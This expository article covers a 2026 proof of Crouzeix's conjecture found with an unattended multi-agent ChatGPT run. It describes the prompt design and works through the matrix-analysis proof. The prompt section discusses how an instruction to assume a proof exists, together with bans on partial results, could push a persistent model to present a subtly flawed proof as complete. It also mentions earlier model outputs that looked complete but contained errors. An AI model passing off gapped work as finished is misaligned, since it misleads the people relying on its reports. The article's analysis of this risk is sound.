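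λ = (r − 1/2) / r².

This is about 0.28 at r = 0.6 and 0.004 at r = 0.501.

The preprint also gives a formula for the limiting rate. Suppose that W(A) touches its tangent line in the direction n at a point σ₀ that is not an eigenvalue, and that the largest eigenvalue of H(n) is simple, with unit eigenvector v. If σ = σ₀ + εn for small ε, then λ is approximately ε / ‖(σ₀I − A)v‖². For the matrix T with rows (0.6, 1.6) and (0, −0.6), the point σ₀ = 1 and the vector v = (2, 1)/√5 give a rate of 1/0.64, or about 1.56. At ε = 0.01, the formula gives 0.0156, and the true eigenvalue is 0.0151.

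Several eigenvalues of Q(σ) can vanish together if W(A) has a straight edge. One of Jin's examples is the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 + 2i, 0 and −1, whose numerical range has a vertical edge from 1 to 1 + 2i. As σ approaches the middle of that edge from the right, two eigenvalues of Q(σ) shrink at the same rate and the other two stay well away from 0. Under suitable conditions, the number of small eigenvalues equals the dimension of the eigenspace of H(n) that belongs to the edge. Jin calls this a "face detector".

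Boundary points that are themselves eigenvalues of A behave differently, because ‖Z⁻¹‖ is unbounded there. Q(σ) then has an eigenvalue 1/ε, which grows without limit as ε → 0, and whether another eigenvalue goes to 0 depends on the matrix. For the diagonal matrix with entries 0 and 1, the eigenvalues of Q(1 + ε) are 1/(1 + ε) and 1/ε, and neither goes to 0. With entries 1 and 1 + i, the second eigenvalue is ε/(1 + ε²), which goes to 0. The preprint leaves open how all the eigenvalues behave when A has too few eigenvectors at such a point.

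### How close it came to the conjecture

The February preprint states the conjecture on its first page as inequality (1.1) and gives 1 + √2 as the best known constant. For the method, Jin cites work by the Delyons, by Crouzeix, and by Crouzeix and Palencia. The references also include a 2025 paper on double-layer potentials by Felix Schwenninger and J. de Vries. Schwenninger later wrote the second proof with one coauthor.

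By February Jin was already studying the right object, the weight, but asking a different question about it. The preprint examines the weight at one boundary point at a time, not the average around the whole curve, and its theorems do not deal with the companion term. They give no bound on ‖p(A)‖, so the constant remained at 1 + √2. A vanishing eigenvalue is not an obstacle to the older proofs either, because they need the weights to be positive semidefinite but not to stay above any fixed positive level. The practical consequence is for numerical work. As Jin noted in the abstract of the 11 February version, a curve too close to W(A) makes the discretized integrals ill-conditioned, so small errors in the input can cause large errors in the output.

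The preprint is good evidence of Jin's knowledge of matrix analysis. Its arguments use standard graduate-level results, such as Weyl's inequality, which limits how far the eigenvalues of a Hermitian matrix can move when the matrix changes slightly, and the Davis–Kahan theorem, which gives a similar limit for eigenvectors. Most of the steps are short, but choosing the question still took some familiarity with the literature. Jin also tested the predicted rates numerically on one randomly generated 5-by-5 matrix and several small examples.

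It is less clear how much of this Jin did unaided. The version of 9 February has no statement about AI between the closing discussion and the references, where authors often put one. Its note on reproducibility mentions two Python scripts and the libraries NumPy and Matplotlib. Jin may still have used a language model, since many authors who use one do not mention it, but it could not have been GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI released that model on 9 July.

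### Later preprints

Jin posted the first version of the proof on 27 July, and revised versions followed, the fourth on 7 August. China Newsweek reported that Jin posted another preprint on the conjecture on 1 September and described it as a major advance, though it had not yet been peer-reviewed. *The Complete Crouzeix Conjecture in Dimension Three and the Clouâtre-Ostermann-Ransford conjecture* (2026) cites a paper by Jin called "Rigidity at the extremal Crouzeix constant". Judging by the title, it is about what a matrix must look like if its ratio is exactly 2. It may be the September preprint, but the paper that cites it dates from August, so they may be separate papers.

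The July preprint is much more explicit about the use of AI than the February one. According to the China Newsweek report on 网易, Jin wrote in the July preprint's first version that ChatGPT had come up with a key step, which was to change the values used in the calculation and the way the results are combined so that the part that had blocked earlier arguments cancels exactly.

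## The prompt and the sixteen-hour run

The run that produced this step began with one long prompt, which Jin had adapted from *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. OpenAI released its prompt in July 2026 together with a proof of the conjecture, a fifty-year-old problem in graph theory.

Townsend and Greenbaum describe the run in *The Neurosurgery Resident Who Proved Crouzeix's Conjecture*, an article for SIAM News, the newsletter of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. Weisstein dates the article to 15 August 2026. Jin later uploaded the prompt and a record of the ChatGPT conversation, with private details removed, to GitHub, according to China Newsweek's report on 网易. The repository also holds successive manuscripts and a formal verification of the proof, mathematician Brett Wick writes in his Washington University in St. Louis essay.

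### What happened during the run

Jin used GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT Work, the mode in which the model can run unattended for hours. Sol is the flagship of three models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026); the other two, Terra and Luna, are cheaper. The press accounts do not give the date of the run, but it must have been between 9 July, when OpenAI released the model, and 27 July, when Jin posted the preprint. Jin therefore adapted the prompt, ran it and wrote up the result in at most eighteen days.

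Jin did not intervene once the run had started. The sixteen-hour figure comes from Jin. Townsend passed it on to China Newsweek but did not know in detail what the model did during that time. IT之家 reports that the prompt called for many agents, which are copies of the model working in parallel, but does not say how many. Neither IT之家 nor Wick's essay gives a cost. IT之家 also reports that the model proposed, rejected and reworked tens of thousands of hypotheses. That is possible with many agents, but the article does not name a source for the number.

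It is also unclear whether this was Jin's first attempt. Townsend spoke of the run in which ChatGPT finally gave the proof, so earlier runs may have failed. The number of attempts matters because one success in one attempt is much better evidence for a method than one success in fifty.

For a year, Townsend had regularly asked ChatGPT to prove the conjecture. Sometimes the model produced an argument that looked complete until Townsend found the mistake, and sometimes it got stuck at a crucial step. Townsend tried again on 30 July, and ChatGPT searched the internet, returned a link to Jin's preprint and reported finding no errors in it.

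Townsend says Jin's run ended with a proof, but the preprint is more than a transcript of that run. In the 7 August version of *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*, Jin credits ChatGPT with the idea for the sampling step and with help on the exposition, bibliography and typesetting. Jin also thanks Elijah Winners for suggesting a simplification in the sampling part of the proof.

### The cycle double cover conjecture

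A graph here is a set of points joined by edges, and a cycle is a closed loop that visits no point twice. A cycle double cover is a collection of cycles that together use every edge exactly twice. For example, the four triangular faces of a tetrahedron form a cycle double cover of its edges, because each edge borders two faces. A bridge is an edge whose removal would cut off one part of the graph from another. No cycle can pass through a bridge, so a graph that contains one cannot have a cycle double cover. In the 1970s several mathematicians independently conjectured that every graph without bridges has a cycle double cover.

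OpenAI timed its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture to the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The paper, *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, is three pages long, and OpenAI credits the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

It is enough to prove the result for graphs in which three edges meet at every point, because the general case follows. An earlier theorem, proved independently by Kilpatrick and Jaeger, shows that each edge can be labeled with a nonzero string of three bits so that the three labels at every point add up to zero modulo 2. The new proof replaces each label f with a pair of strings, a and a + f, chosen so that each of the eight possible strings occurs either twice or not at all at every point. The edges whose pair contains a given string then form separate cycles.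 Each edge has two strings, so the cycles for all eight strings together cover it exactly twice. The pairs must also agree at both ends of every edge. This condition is a system of linear equations modulo 2, and a parity count shows that it always has a solution.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, thought that people could have found this proof in the 1980s. Bloom traced its main ideas to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI did not cite. He thought the crucial step was a small, counterintuitive change to the obvious labelling. A person might have tried the obvious labelling, seen it fail and concluded that the problem could not be so easy. Jin's proof similarly combines known tools with an unexpected choice of where to evaluate a known expression.

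OpenAI's cycle double cover run took just under an hour with 64 agents, while Jin's run took about sixteen hours. The difference doesn't show that Crouzeix's conjecture was harder for the model, because the number of agents in Jin's run is unknown and one run used Sol Ultra while the other used Sol. OpenAI's run used up to 64 agent-hours, which is what four agents would use in sixteen hours.

### The instructions and what they guard against

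OpenAI's prompt fills about two pages. It begins with an exact statement of the problem and a list of results that do not count as a solution, such as proofs for special classes of graphs, computer checks up to a fixed size and reductions to another unproved conjecture. Most of the rest is about how to manage the search. It already includes the instructions on diversity, adversarial checking and persistence that Wick admires Jin's prompt for combining. Jin's contribution was to recognise that these instructions would suit a problem in matrix analysis and to rewrite the prompt for it.

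Asking for diverse approaches counters models' tendency to keep elaborating their first plausible idea long after it has stopped being useful. OpenAI had a coordinating agent keep a register of approaches, grouped into families by mathematical idea rather than wording. Most agents were not told which approach currently looked best, and if too many ended up in one family, the coordinator had to redirect some. Jin's prompt also asked for separate families. For Crouzeix's conjecture, the obvious risk was that every agent would try to refine the short algebraic argument behind the constant 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. No rearrangement of that argument could improve the constant, so the search could have run for weeks without lowering it.

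Another way to waste a search is to reduce the conjecture to a lemma that is just as hard. For example, Crouzeix's result on Blaschke products reduces the conjecture to proving the bound of 2 for functions of one special form, which is equivalent to the full conjecture. A model could easily present this reduction as a proof with one detail missing. OpenAI instructed the coordinator to mark such a route as blocked and to send agents back only if one of them proposed a materially new mechanism. Jin's prompt likewise required the model to abandon approaches that only moved the difficulty into an equally hard lemma.

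Adversarial agents had to attack every candidate proof. They address a problem Townsend had met, that a long argument can sound reasonable at each step and still be wrong. OpenAI listed the mistakes it expected in graph theory, such as counting a closed walk that repeats an edge as a cycle, or creating a bridge during a reduction. According to Wick, Jin's prompt called for checks for gaps, circular reasoning, unjustified assumptions and false intermediate claims. Claims about matrices are often easy to test on small examples. For instance, the inequality m ≥ 0, which would have lowered the 2017 bound to 2, fails for some 3-by-3 matrices, so an agent could refute it with a single example.

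The agents also had to return lemmas, equations, constructions or counterexamples. OpenAI told the coordinator to reject status reports and "vague optimism", and Jin would not accept a report that an approach looked promising. Another agent can check whether an equation is right, and a counterexample to a proposed lemma saves the other agents from trying to prove that lemma.

Both prompts tell the model to start new rounds if the first wave fails, redirecting its effort and reopening blocked approaches only when it has a new idea. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that most of OpenAI's prompt is scaffolding to make the model put in the necessary effort. That prompt tells the model to spend at least eight hours before even thinking of returning or giving up. The model returned a correct proof in under an hour, so it evidently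 did not treat eight hours as a minimum for a successful run.

Jin's rules on internet access were stricter than OpenAI's. OpenAI allowed searches for standard theorems and general background, but not for a solution or for whether the conjecture was still open. Jin's instructions barred the model from using the internet at all and from reading earlier conversations, other projects or local files, according to China Newsweek. A model that looks up a famous conjecture will find that experts have failed to prove it, which gives it a reason to stop.

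The isolation also affects who deserves credit for the idea, because it kept the model from seeing any notes Jin might have left in earlier chats. The model could still use mathematics it had learned in training and anything Jin put in the prompt. IT之家 describes the model as physically cut off from the network. China Newsweek, however, cites the task description as the source of the restriction, and a written instruction is a weaker safeguard than a technical block.

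### Assuming that a proof exists

Both prompts contain the instruction to "assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists". Without it, a model given a well-known conjecture can simply and truthfully answer that the problem is open, summarise the partial results and stop. OpenAI also explicitly banned that answer, which left the model no option but to attempt a solution, as The Decoder observes. Sutherland sees a similar effect among people. Experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and so it stays unsolved.

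Wick calls this the dangerous part of the prompt. A conjecture may be false, or its proof may be far beyond the model's ability. If an affirmative proof is the only acceptable result, a persistent system may accept a proof with a subtle gap rather than report failure.

If the conjecture were false, every affirmative proof of it would contain an error, so a run allowed to end only with such a proof could end only when the adversarial agents missed an error. Even if the conjecture is true, a long search gives errors more chances to slip through. Suppose the agents catch 99 out of every 100 flawed proofs. If the model produces 300 flawed proofs and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The real error rates are unknown, but the longer the model keeps trying, the less one can rely on its own checks, and the more the result needs checking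 by someone outside the run.

Jin's use of the instruction was fairly safe by this standard. Years of numerical searches had found no matrix with a ratio above 2, which gave good reason to believe the conjecture, and Townsend, Greenbaum and Crouzeix checked the result afterwards. The instruction would be riskier for a conjecture with little evidence behind it, or for a user with no expert to check the result.

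OpenAI's prompt is inconsistent about whether the coordinator may return a partial result. One instruction allows it, if no complete proof survives, to report the strongest result it has rigorously proved and the exact gap that remains. A few lines later, another instruction forbids returning any partial result. Jin's version seems to have kept the stricter rule, since China Newsweek reports that the task could end only with a complete proof that had passed the checks.

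Wick would allow three outcomes: a proof, a counterexample or a precisely characterised obstruction. For Crouzeix's conjecture, a counterexample would have been a matrix and a polynomial with a ratio above 2, which anyone with a computer could have checked in minutes. To report an obstruction in Wick's sense, the model would have to identify rigorously the exact barrier, itself as hard as a theorem, that stops several independent approaches.

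The example in Ransford and Schwenninger's 2017 note, where the constant is exactly 1 + √2, is close to what Wick has in mind, at least for a single approach. But under Wick's rule, a model that found the same example in July 2026 could have reported it as an obstruction and stopped, even though a modified version of the same method could prove the constant 2. One fix would be to accept an obstruction only after a fixed number of further rounds had failed to get past it.

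### Which instructions mattered

One success without controls cannot show which of these instructions mattered, or whether any did. Similar prompts worked on two old conjectures within a month, which is some evidence that the instructions help. But both cases became known because they succeeded, and Bloom points out that AI companies try many open problems at once and report only the successes.

The model may explain more of the success than the prompt does. Townsend noticed a clear improvement in mathematics between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and told China Newsweek that the new generation might have crossed a threshold. Townsend's earlier failed attempts do not show which mattered more, because they differed from Jin's in more than the prompt, and most used older models.

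Lorist and Schwenninger used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro differently. On 25 and 26 July they used it to re-examine the proof of the constant 1 + √2 and look for improvements, and they too reached 2. They brought years of research to this, including work by colleagues that Schwenninger credited in an interview with ter Denge, in *UT researcher cracks 20-year-old maths problem*. An elaborate prompt for an unattended search was therefore not the only way to make progress on the conjecture with this generation of models, though a person without that background may have needed one.

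To find out more, Wick proposes running four versions of the search on a genuine research problem:

- Jin's strategy with as few changes as possible;
- the same search without the instruction to assume that a proof exists;
- a search for which an expert in the field has chosen the families of approaches;
- a search that spends much of its effort on looking for counterexamples and trying to break proposed lemmas.

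Complete solutions will be rare, so Wick would also count lemmas, reformulations, reductions and connections that an expert had not already seen. Wick suggests running small exploratory searches on several candidate problems before committing a large computing budget to one, because the choice of problem may matter as much as the prompt.

These comparisons would test the effect of the prompt's assumption that a proof exists, which is its most questionable line. They would not isolate the effects of the adversarial agents, the register of approaches or the ban on internet access, which all stay in place in Wick's versions. Isolating those would require removing each instruction separately. Each version would also need many runs, because two prompts that each had an even chance of success would still produce one success and one failure half the time if each were run only once.

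Crouzeix's conjecture could itself serve as a test problem, but only for a model that has no internet access and whose training ended before Jin posted the proof. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI released on 9 July finished training before then.

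## The first half of Jin's proof: building a positive matrix function

Earlier proofs applied the double-layer average to f itself and then had to control one companion term. Jin applies it to a family of functions built from f, one for each number w in the open unit disk. The averages form a single matrix-valued function H(w), and the companion terms of all the powers of f collect in one correction to it. *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* sets out the argument in four steps, where B is a matrix close to A and T = f(B):

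1. Average (1 + wf)/(1 − wf) over the boundary curve. The result, H(w), equals I at w = 0 and has a nonnegative real part.
2. Show that H(w) is (I − wT)⁻¹ plus a correction that is a polynomial in B*.
3. Write the correction in terms of the eigenvectors of B, where it becomes diagonal, and choose points w and vectors that cancel it from an inequality. This is the sampling step.
4. Compare the two weighted sums of the matrices (Tᵏ)*Tᵏ that remain, and deduce that ‖T‖ ≤ 2.

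A limit then carries the bound from B to A. A matrix M has a nonnegative real part if Re M is positive semidefinite.

The version of 7 August proves a more general theorem, for boundary weights with total mass mI, where m ≥ 2. The numerical range is the case m = 2, in which several terms of the general formulas vanish.

### Replacing the matrix and the region

Jin replaces A with a nearby matrix B that has n distinct eigenvalues, and W(A) with a slightly larger region. This avoids several problems that could make A itself unsuitable for the argument. A may have too few eigenvectors to form a basis, like the matrix J with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Its numerical range may have corners, where there is no single normal direction, or may be only a segment or a point. An eigenvalue of A may also lie on the boundary of W(A), and the inverse (σI − A)⁻¹ does not exist when σ equals that eigenvalue.

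Such a B exists arbitrarily close to A. A matrix has a repeated eigenvalue only if the discriminant of its characteristic polynomial is 0. The discriminant is a polynomial in the entries of the matrix, and it is not the zero polynomial, since it is nonzero for the diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1, 2, …, n. A nonzero polynomial cannot vanish throughout a ball, so every ball around A contains a matrix with distinct eigenvalues.

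Changing A to B moves the numerical range by at most ‖B − A‖, because for every unit vector x

|x*Bx − x*Ax| = |x*(B − A)x| ≤ ‖B − A‖.

Jin takes the region to be Ω_ε, the set of all points at distance less than ε from W(A). It is convex, and its boundary has a continuously turning tangent even if W(A) has corners. For example, if W(A) is the segment from 1 to i, Ω_ε has the shape of a running track, with two straight sides and two half-circles. The boundary is smooth enough for the double-layer calculus, which needs only the outward normal to vary continuously along it.

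The order of the two limits matters. First fix ε, and choose B with ‖B − A‖ < ε/2, so that W(B) lies inside Ω_ε. Let m_ε be the largest value of |f| on Ω_ε and its boundary. If m_ε is 0, then f(A) = 0 and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise one applies the four steps to f/m_ε, which is at most 1 in absolute value, and gets

‖f(B)‖ ≤ 2m_ε.

Now let B approach A while ε stays fixed. Since f(B) tends to f(A), the same bound holds for f(A). Then let ε go to 0. Since f is continuous, m_ε tends to the largest value of |f| on W(A).

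The argument would fail in the opposite order, because W(B) can extend outside W(A). For example, if A = J, then W(A) is the disk of radius 0.5. The matrix B with rows (0.1, 1) and (0, −0.1) has distinct eigenvalues 0.1 and −0.1, and ‖B − J‖ = 0.1. But W(B) is an ellipse with half-axes of about 0.51 and 0.5, so it does not fit in the disk. If the region had already shrunk to W(J), some of the boundary weights for B would not be positive semidefinite.

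Jin uses the eigenvectors of B in the proof, but the resulting bound, 2m_ε, does not depend on them. It is therefore harmless that some eigenvectors of B become nearly parallel as B approaches a matrix A that lacks a basis of eigenvectors. The elementary eigenvector bound, by contrast, contains the factor ‖S‖ ‖S⁻¹‖. If we replace 0.1 with δ in the example, the eigenvectors of B are multiples of (1, 0) and (1, −2δ), and this factor grows without limit as δ → 0.

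### The function H(w)

From here on, we keep B, the region Ω and its boundary curve fixed, assume f is scaled so that |f| ≤ 1 on Ω and the curve, and write T = f(B). If B has eigenvalues β₁, …, βₙ, then T has eigenvalues λᵢ = f(βᵢ), with |λᵢ| ≤ 1. So I − wT is invertible whenever |w| < 1.

The double-layer average Φ has positive semidefinite weights that sum to I. So Φ(1) = I, and if a function h has a nonnegative real part along the curve, Φ(h) also has a nonnegative real part, because Re Φ(h) = Φ(Re h). We usually can't apply this property to f itself, because we know only that its values lie in the unit disk, and its real part may be negative.

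The standard way to get from the disk to the right half-plane is the Cayley transform, which sends u to (1 + u)/(1 − u). For |u| < 1,

Re (1 + u)/(1 − u) = (1 − |u|²)/|1 − u|² > 0.

Jin puts u = wf(σ) and averages:

H(w) = Φ( (1 + wf)/(1 − wf) ) = ½ ∫ (1 + wf(σ))/(1 − wf(σ)) · P(σ) ds.

The factor w keeps the denominator away from 0 at boundary points where f(σ) = 1. At w = 0 the function inside the average is the constant 1, so H(0) = I. For every other w in the disk its real part is positive, so Re H(w) is positive semidefinite. H also depends holomorphically on w, as one can see by expanding the fraction in a geometric series:

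(1 + wf)/(1 − wf) = 1 + 2wf + 2w²f² + 2w³f³ + …

For |w| ≤ r < 1, the k-th term is at most 2rᵏ in absolute value, so the series converges uniformly along the curve. Averaging term by term gives

H(w) = I + 2wΦ(f) + 2w²Φ(f²) + 2w³Φ(f³) + …

The coefficient of w is 2Φ(f), the only average that appears in the proof of the bound 1 + √2. The averages of the higher powers of f add new information because Φ is not multiplicative. Φ(f²) generally differs from Φ(f)², so one cannot compute Φ(f²) from Φ(f).

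Each coefficient after the first has norm at most 2, since ‖Φ(fᵏ)‖ ≤ 1. But the condition Re H(w) ⪰ 0 (where ⪰ 0 means "is positive semidefinite") is stronger than these bounds together. For example, if a scalar function 1 + c₁w + c₂w² + … has nonnegative real part on the disk, then its coefficients satisfy |cₖ| ≤ 2, but if c₁ = 2, all the later coefficients must also equal 2. Positivity links the powers of f in a similar way. Lorist and Schwenninger work with the same averages as a sequence and do not combine them into a function of w.

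The condition H(0) = I already excludes Ransford and Schwenninger's example with the constant 1 + √2. In their example, the partner of 1 is −1, so H(0) would be ½(I − I) = 0.

### Comparing H(w) with (I − wT)⁻¹

To get from H to a statement about T, apply the double-layer identity to each power of f. Write gₖ for the partner of fᵏ. Since fᵏ applied to B is Tᵏ, the identity becomes

2Φ(fᵏ) = Tᵏ + gₖ(B)*.

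Putting this into the series for H separates it into two parts:

H(w) = (I + wT + w²T² + …) + (w g₁(B)* + w² g₂(B)* + …) = (I − wT)⁻¹ + E(w).

The first part contains everything we want to know about T. The second part, E(w), is the correction. It consists of the companion terms of all the powers of f and is 0 at w = 0.

E(w) belongs to the algebra generated by B*, which consists of all polynomials in B*. Any holomorphic function of a matrix equals a polynomial in that matrix, so gₖ(B) is a polynomial in B, and its adjoint is a polynomial in B*. The polynomials in B* are n-by-n matrices, so they form a finite-dimensional space, and any convergent sum of them is also a polynomial in B*.

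If Ω is the unit disk, every gₖ is constant and E(w) is a multiple of I that is zero when f(0) = 0. On other regions the correction is usually more complicated.

The ellipse from the earlier sections shows what it looks like. Let B be the matrix with rows (0.6, 1.6) and (0, −0.6), let Ω be the interior of its numerical range, and let f(z) = z, so that T = B. As before, g₁(z) = z/9, and the same integral with f² in place of f gives g₂(z) = z²/81 + 8/45. Because B² = 0.36·I, the matrix g₂(B) is (41/225)·I, or about 0.18·I. To second order in w, then,

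(I − wT)⁻¹ = I + wT + 0.36w²·I + …

H(w) = I + w(T + T*/9) + 0.54w²·I + …

The correction is small in the first-order term, but in the second-order term it is half as large as T². A proof that treated the companion terms of higher powers as negligible would fail even for this 2-by-2 matrix.

### A diagonal correction

An arbitrary n-by-n matrix correction would contain n² unknown functions of w. The eigenvectors of B reduce these to n. Let S have the eigenvectors of B as its columns, and let Λ be the diagonal matrix with entries λ₁, …, λₙ. Then T = SΛS⁻¹, and each gₖ(B) is likewise S times a diagonal matrix times S⁻¹. Taking adjoints reverses the order of the factors, so

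E(w) = (S⁻¹)* Ψ(w) S*,

where Ψ(w) is diagonal. Its i-th diagonal entry ψᵢ(w) is the sum of the terms wᵏ times the complex conjugate of gₖ(βᵢ).

Now multiply H(w) by S* on the left and by S on the right. With G = S*S, the matrix of inner products of the eigenvectors, this gives

S*H(w)S = G(I − wΛ)⁻¹ + Ψ(w)G.

Each entry has a simple form. In row i and column j it is

Gᵢⱼ · ( 1/(1 − wλⱼ) + ψᵢ(w) ).

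The known part depends on w through the column's eigenvalue, and the unknown part depends only on the row. In the example, unit eigenvectors of B are (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.6), so G has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). The two unknown functions begin

ψ₁(w) = w/15 + 41w²/225 + …,  ψ₂(w) = −w/15 + 41w²/225 − …

Jin does not need to estimate these functions. The proof of the bound 1 + √2 required showing that the partner function satisfies |g| ≤ 1 on Ω, but here Jin only needs the correction to be diagonal and to vanish at w = 0.

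The eigenvectors have to come from B, because T may not determine them. If f takes the same value at two eigenvalues of B, then T has a repeated eigenvalue and more than one possible eigenbasis. One example is f(z) = z³ − 0.36z, with the same B and Ω. On the ellipse |f| is at most 0.8, so no rescaling is needed. Since f is 0 at both 0.6 and −0.6, f(B) is 0, and every basis of the plane is an eigenbasis for it. But the companion term of f is −(4/405)B*, which is not a multiple of I, so in a basis chosen without regard to B, the correction would in general not take the diagonal form.

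Because the eigenvector basis of B is fixed from the start, the λᵢ can repeat. T is still SΛS⁻¹, Ψ(w) is still diagonal, and the formula for the entries doesn't require the λᵢ to differ. Elijah Winners suggested using this auxiliary basis as a simplification, since it removes the need to adjust f so that it takes different values at different eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of B could also repeat if B had a full basis of eigenvectors, but requiring them to be distinct is an easy way to guarantee such a basis.

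### The Herglotz kernel

The real part of S*H(w)S is S*(Re H(w))S, which is again positive semidefinite. This is a separate condition at each w, and the Herglotz kernel turns it into inequalities that involve several values of w.

Let F be any holomorphic function on the unit disk whose values are n-by-n matrices with nonnegative real part. Its Herglotz kernel is

L(w, z) = (F(w) + F(z)*)/(1 − wz̄).

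The lemma states that for all points w₀, …, w_N in the disk and all vectors ξ₀, …, ξ_N,

Σ ξᵢ* L(wᵢ, wⱼ) ξⱼ ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs i, j. In other words, the block matrix with blocks L(wᵢ, wⱼ) is positive semidefinite. The points may be chosen freely, and some of them may coincide.

With a single point, the lemma only restates the assumption that F(w) has a nonnegative real part, but with two points it also limits which values F can take together. Suppose F is a scalar function with F(0) = 1 and F(1/2) = 4. Both values are positive, as the assumption requires. But the kernel sampled at 0 and 1/2 gives the matrix with rows (2, 5) and (5, 32/3), whose determinant, 64/3 − 25, is negative. So no F that satisfies the lemma's assumptions can take both values. The same calculation shows that if F(0) = 1 and F(1/2) is real, then F(1/2) must lie between 1/3 and 3.

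The proof takes a few lines. On the unit circle, define the vector-valued function

η(ζ) = Σ ξⱼ/(1 − w̄ⱼζ).

For r < 1, the average of η(ζ)* · 2 Re F(rζ) · η(ζ) over the circle is nonnegative, because 2 Re F(rζ) is positive semidefinite at every ζ. One can also compute this average exactly. By Cauchy's formula, multiplying a holomorphic function by 1/(1 − wᵢζ̄) and averaging over the circle returns its value at wᵢ. Applying this to F(rζ)/(1 − w̄ⱼζ) gives F(rwᵢ)/(1 − wᵢw̄ⱼ), and the adjoint part gives F(rwⱼ)* over the same denominator. The average is therefore

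Σ ξᵢ* (F(rwᵢ) + F(rwⱼ)*)/(1 − wᵢw̄ⱼ) ξⱼ ≥ 0.

Letting r tend to 1 proves the lemma.

For the particular function H, *The Complete Crouzeix Conjecture in Dimension Three and the Clouâtre-Ostermann-Ransford conjecture* gives a proof that goes straight back to the boundary weights. Fix a boundary point σ and put a = f(σ). The Herglotz kernel of the ordinary function (1 + wa)/(1 − wa) works out to

2/((1 − wa)(1 − z̄ā)) · ( 1 + (1 − |a|²)(wz̄ + (wz̄)² + …) ).

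Evaluating (wz̄)ᵏ at the chosen points gives the matrix with entries wᵢᵏw̄ⱼᵏ, which is positive semidefinite. The coefficients are nonnegative because |a| ≤ 1. The factor in front preserves positivity because it is twice a function of w times the conjugate of the same function at z. Multiplying by the positive semidefinite weight P(σ) and integrating along the curve gives twice the kernel of H, so the kernel of H is positive. This version avoids integrating over the circle of values of w, and it extends to several functions f₁, …, f_q, with w replaced by a vector of q numbers.

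The unknown functions ψᵢ enter the kernel inequality for S*H(w)S only linearly, through their values at the sampled points. A suitable choice of points and vectors can therefore make their total contribution cancel, even though the values are unknown.

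## The second half of Jin's proof: the sampling step that gives the constant 2

In the basis formed by the eigenvectors of B, Jin's matrix function satisfies

S*H(w)S = G(I − wΛ)⁻¹ + Ψ(w)G.

The first term on the right contains the eigenvalues of T. The second contains n unknown functions ψ₁, …, ψₙ, all equal to 0 at w = 0. The Herglotz kernel gives one inequality for every choice of points in the unit disk and vectors attached to them. Jin chooses n + 1 points for which the unknown functions disappear from the inequality, and the remaining inequality implies ‖T‖ ≤ 2.

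*The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* states this as a theorem about matrices alone, with no region of the plane in it. Let B have distinct eigenvalues, and let T have the same eigenvectors as B and eigenvalues of absolute value at most 1. Suppose there is a holomorphic matrix function H on the unit disk such that

- H(0) = I,
- Re H(w) is positive semidefinite for every w, and
- H(w) − (I − wT)⁻¹ is a polynomial in B* for every w.

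Then ‖T‖ ≤ 2. Jin calls this a completion theorem because (I − wT)⁻¹ has a nonnegative real part for every w only if W(T) lies in the closed unit disk. Otherwise, one has to complete (I − wT)⁻¹ with a suitable polynomial in B*. For the numerical range, the double-layer average supplies H.

### Where to sample

Each sample consists of a point w and a vector ξ. For i = 1, …, n, Jin takes

wᵢ = λ̄ᵢ/2,  ξᵢ = uᵢeᵢ,

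where eᵢ has 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and u = (u₁, …, uₙ) is an arbitrary vector. The last sample is at the origin, w₀ = 0, with a vector v still to be chosen. Several of these points may coincide, since the lemma on the Herglotz kernel allows repetitions.

The vector used at wᵢ has only its i-th coordinate nonzero, so it picks out row i of S*H(w)S, where the only unknown function is ψᵢ. The sample at wᵢ therefore involves only the number ψᵢ(wᵢ), which gives n unknown numbers in total. With general vectors, every function would enter at every point, and there would be n² unknown numbers.

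Sampling at the points w = λ̄ᵢ/2 produces the matrices needed to bound the norm of T. At these points, the factor 1/(1 − wλⱼ) in G(I − wΛ)⁻¹ becomes 1/(1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/2), which expands in powers of λ̄ᵢλⱼ. Because T = SΛS⁻¹ and G = S*S, the matrix with entries Gᵢⱼ(λ̄ᵢλⱼ)ᵏ is S*T*ᵏTᵏS. The k = 1 matrix contains T*T, and the norm of T is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of T*T.

### Cancelling the unknown functions

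The Herglotz kernel divides by 1 − wᵢw̄ⱼ, which here equals 1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/4. Two matrices therefore appear throughout the calculation:

Pᵢⱼ = Gᵢⱼ/(1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/4),  Qᵢⱼ = Gᵢⱼ/(1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/2).

Collecting every term that contains an unknown function gives

2 Re Σ ūᵢ ψᵢ(wᵢ) · [ (Pu)ᵢ + (Gv)ᵢ ].

Here (Pu)ᵢ comes from pairing sample i with all n samples at the conjugate eigenvalues, and (Gv)ᵢ comes from pairing it with the origin. The bracket vanishes for every i if

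v = −G⁻¹Pu,

and G has an inverse because S does. The unknown functions are then gone from the inequality, whatever their values.

Because Ψ(0) = 0, a sample at the origin adds a free vector v without adding any unknown values, whereas an extra sample at another point would in general add as many as n. The extra sample is needed because without it the bracket would be (Pu)ᵢ, and since P is invertible, these numbers cannot all be 0 unless u = 0.

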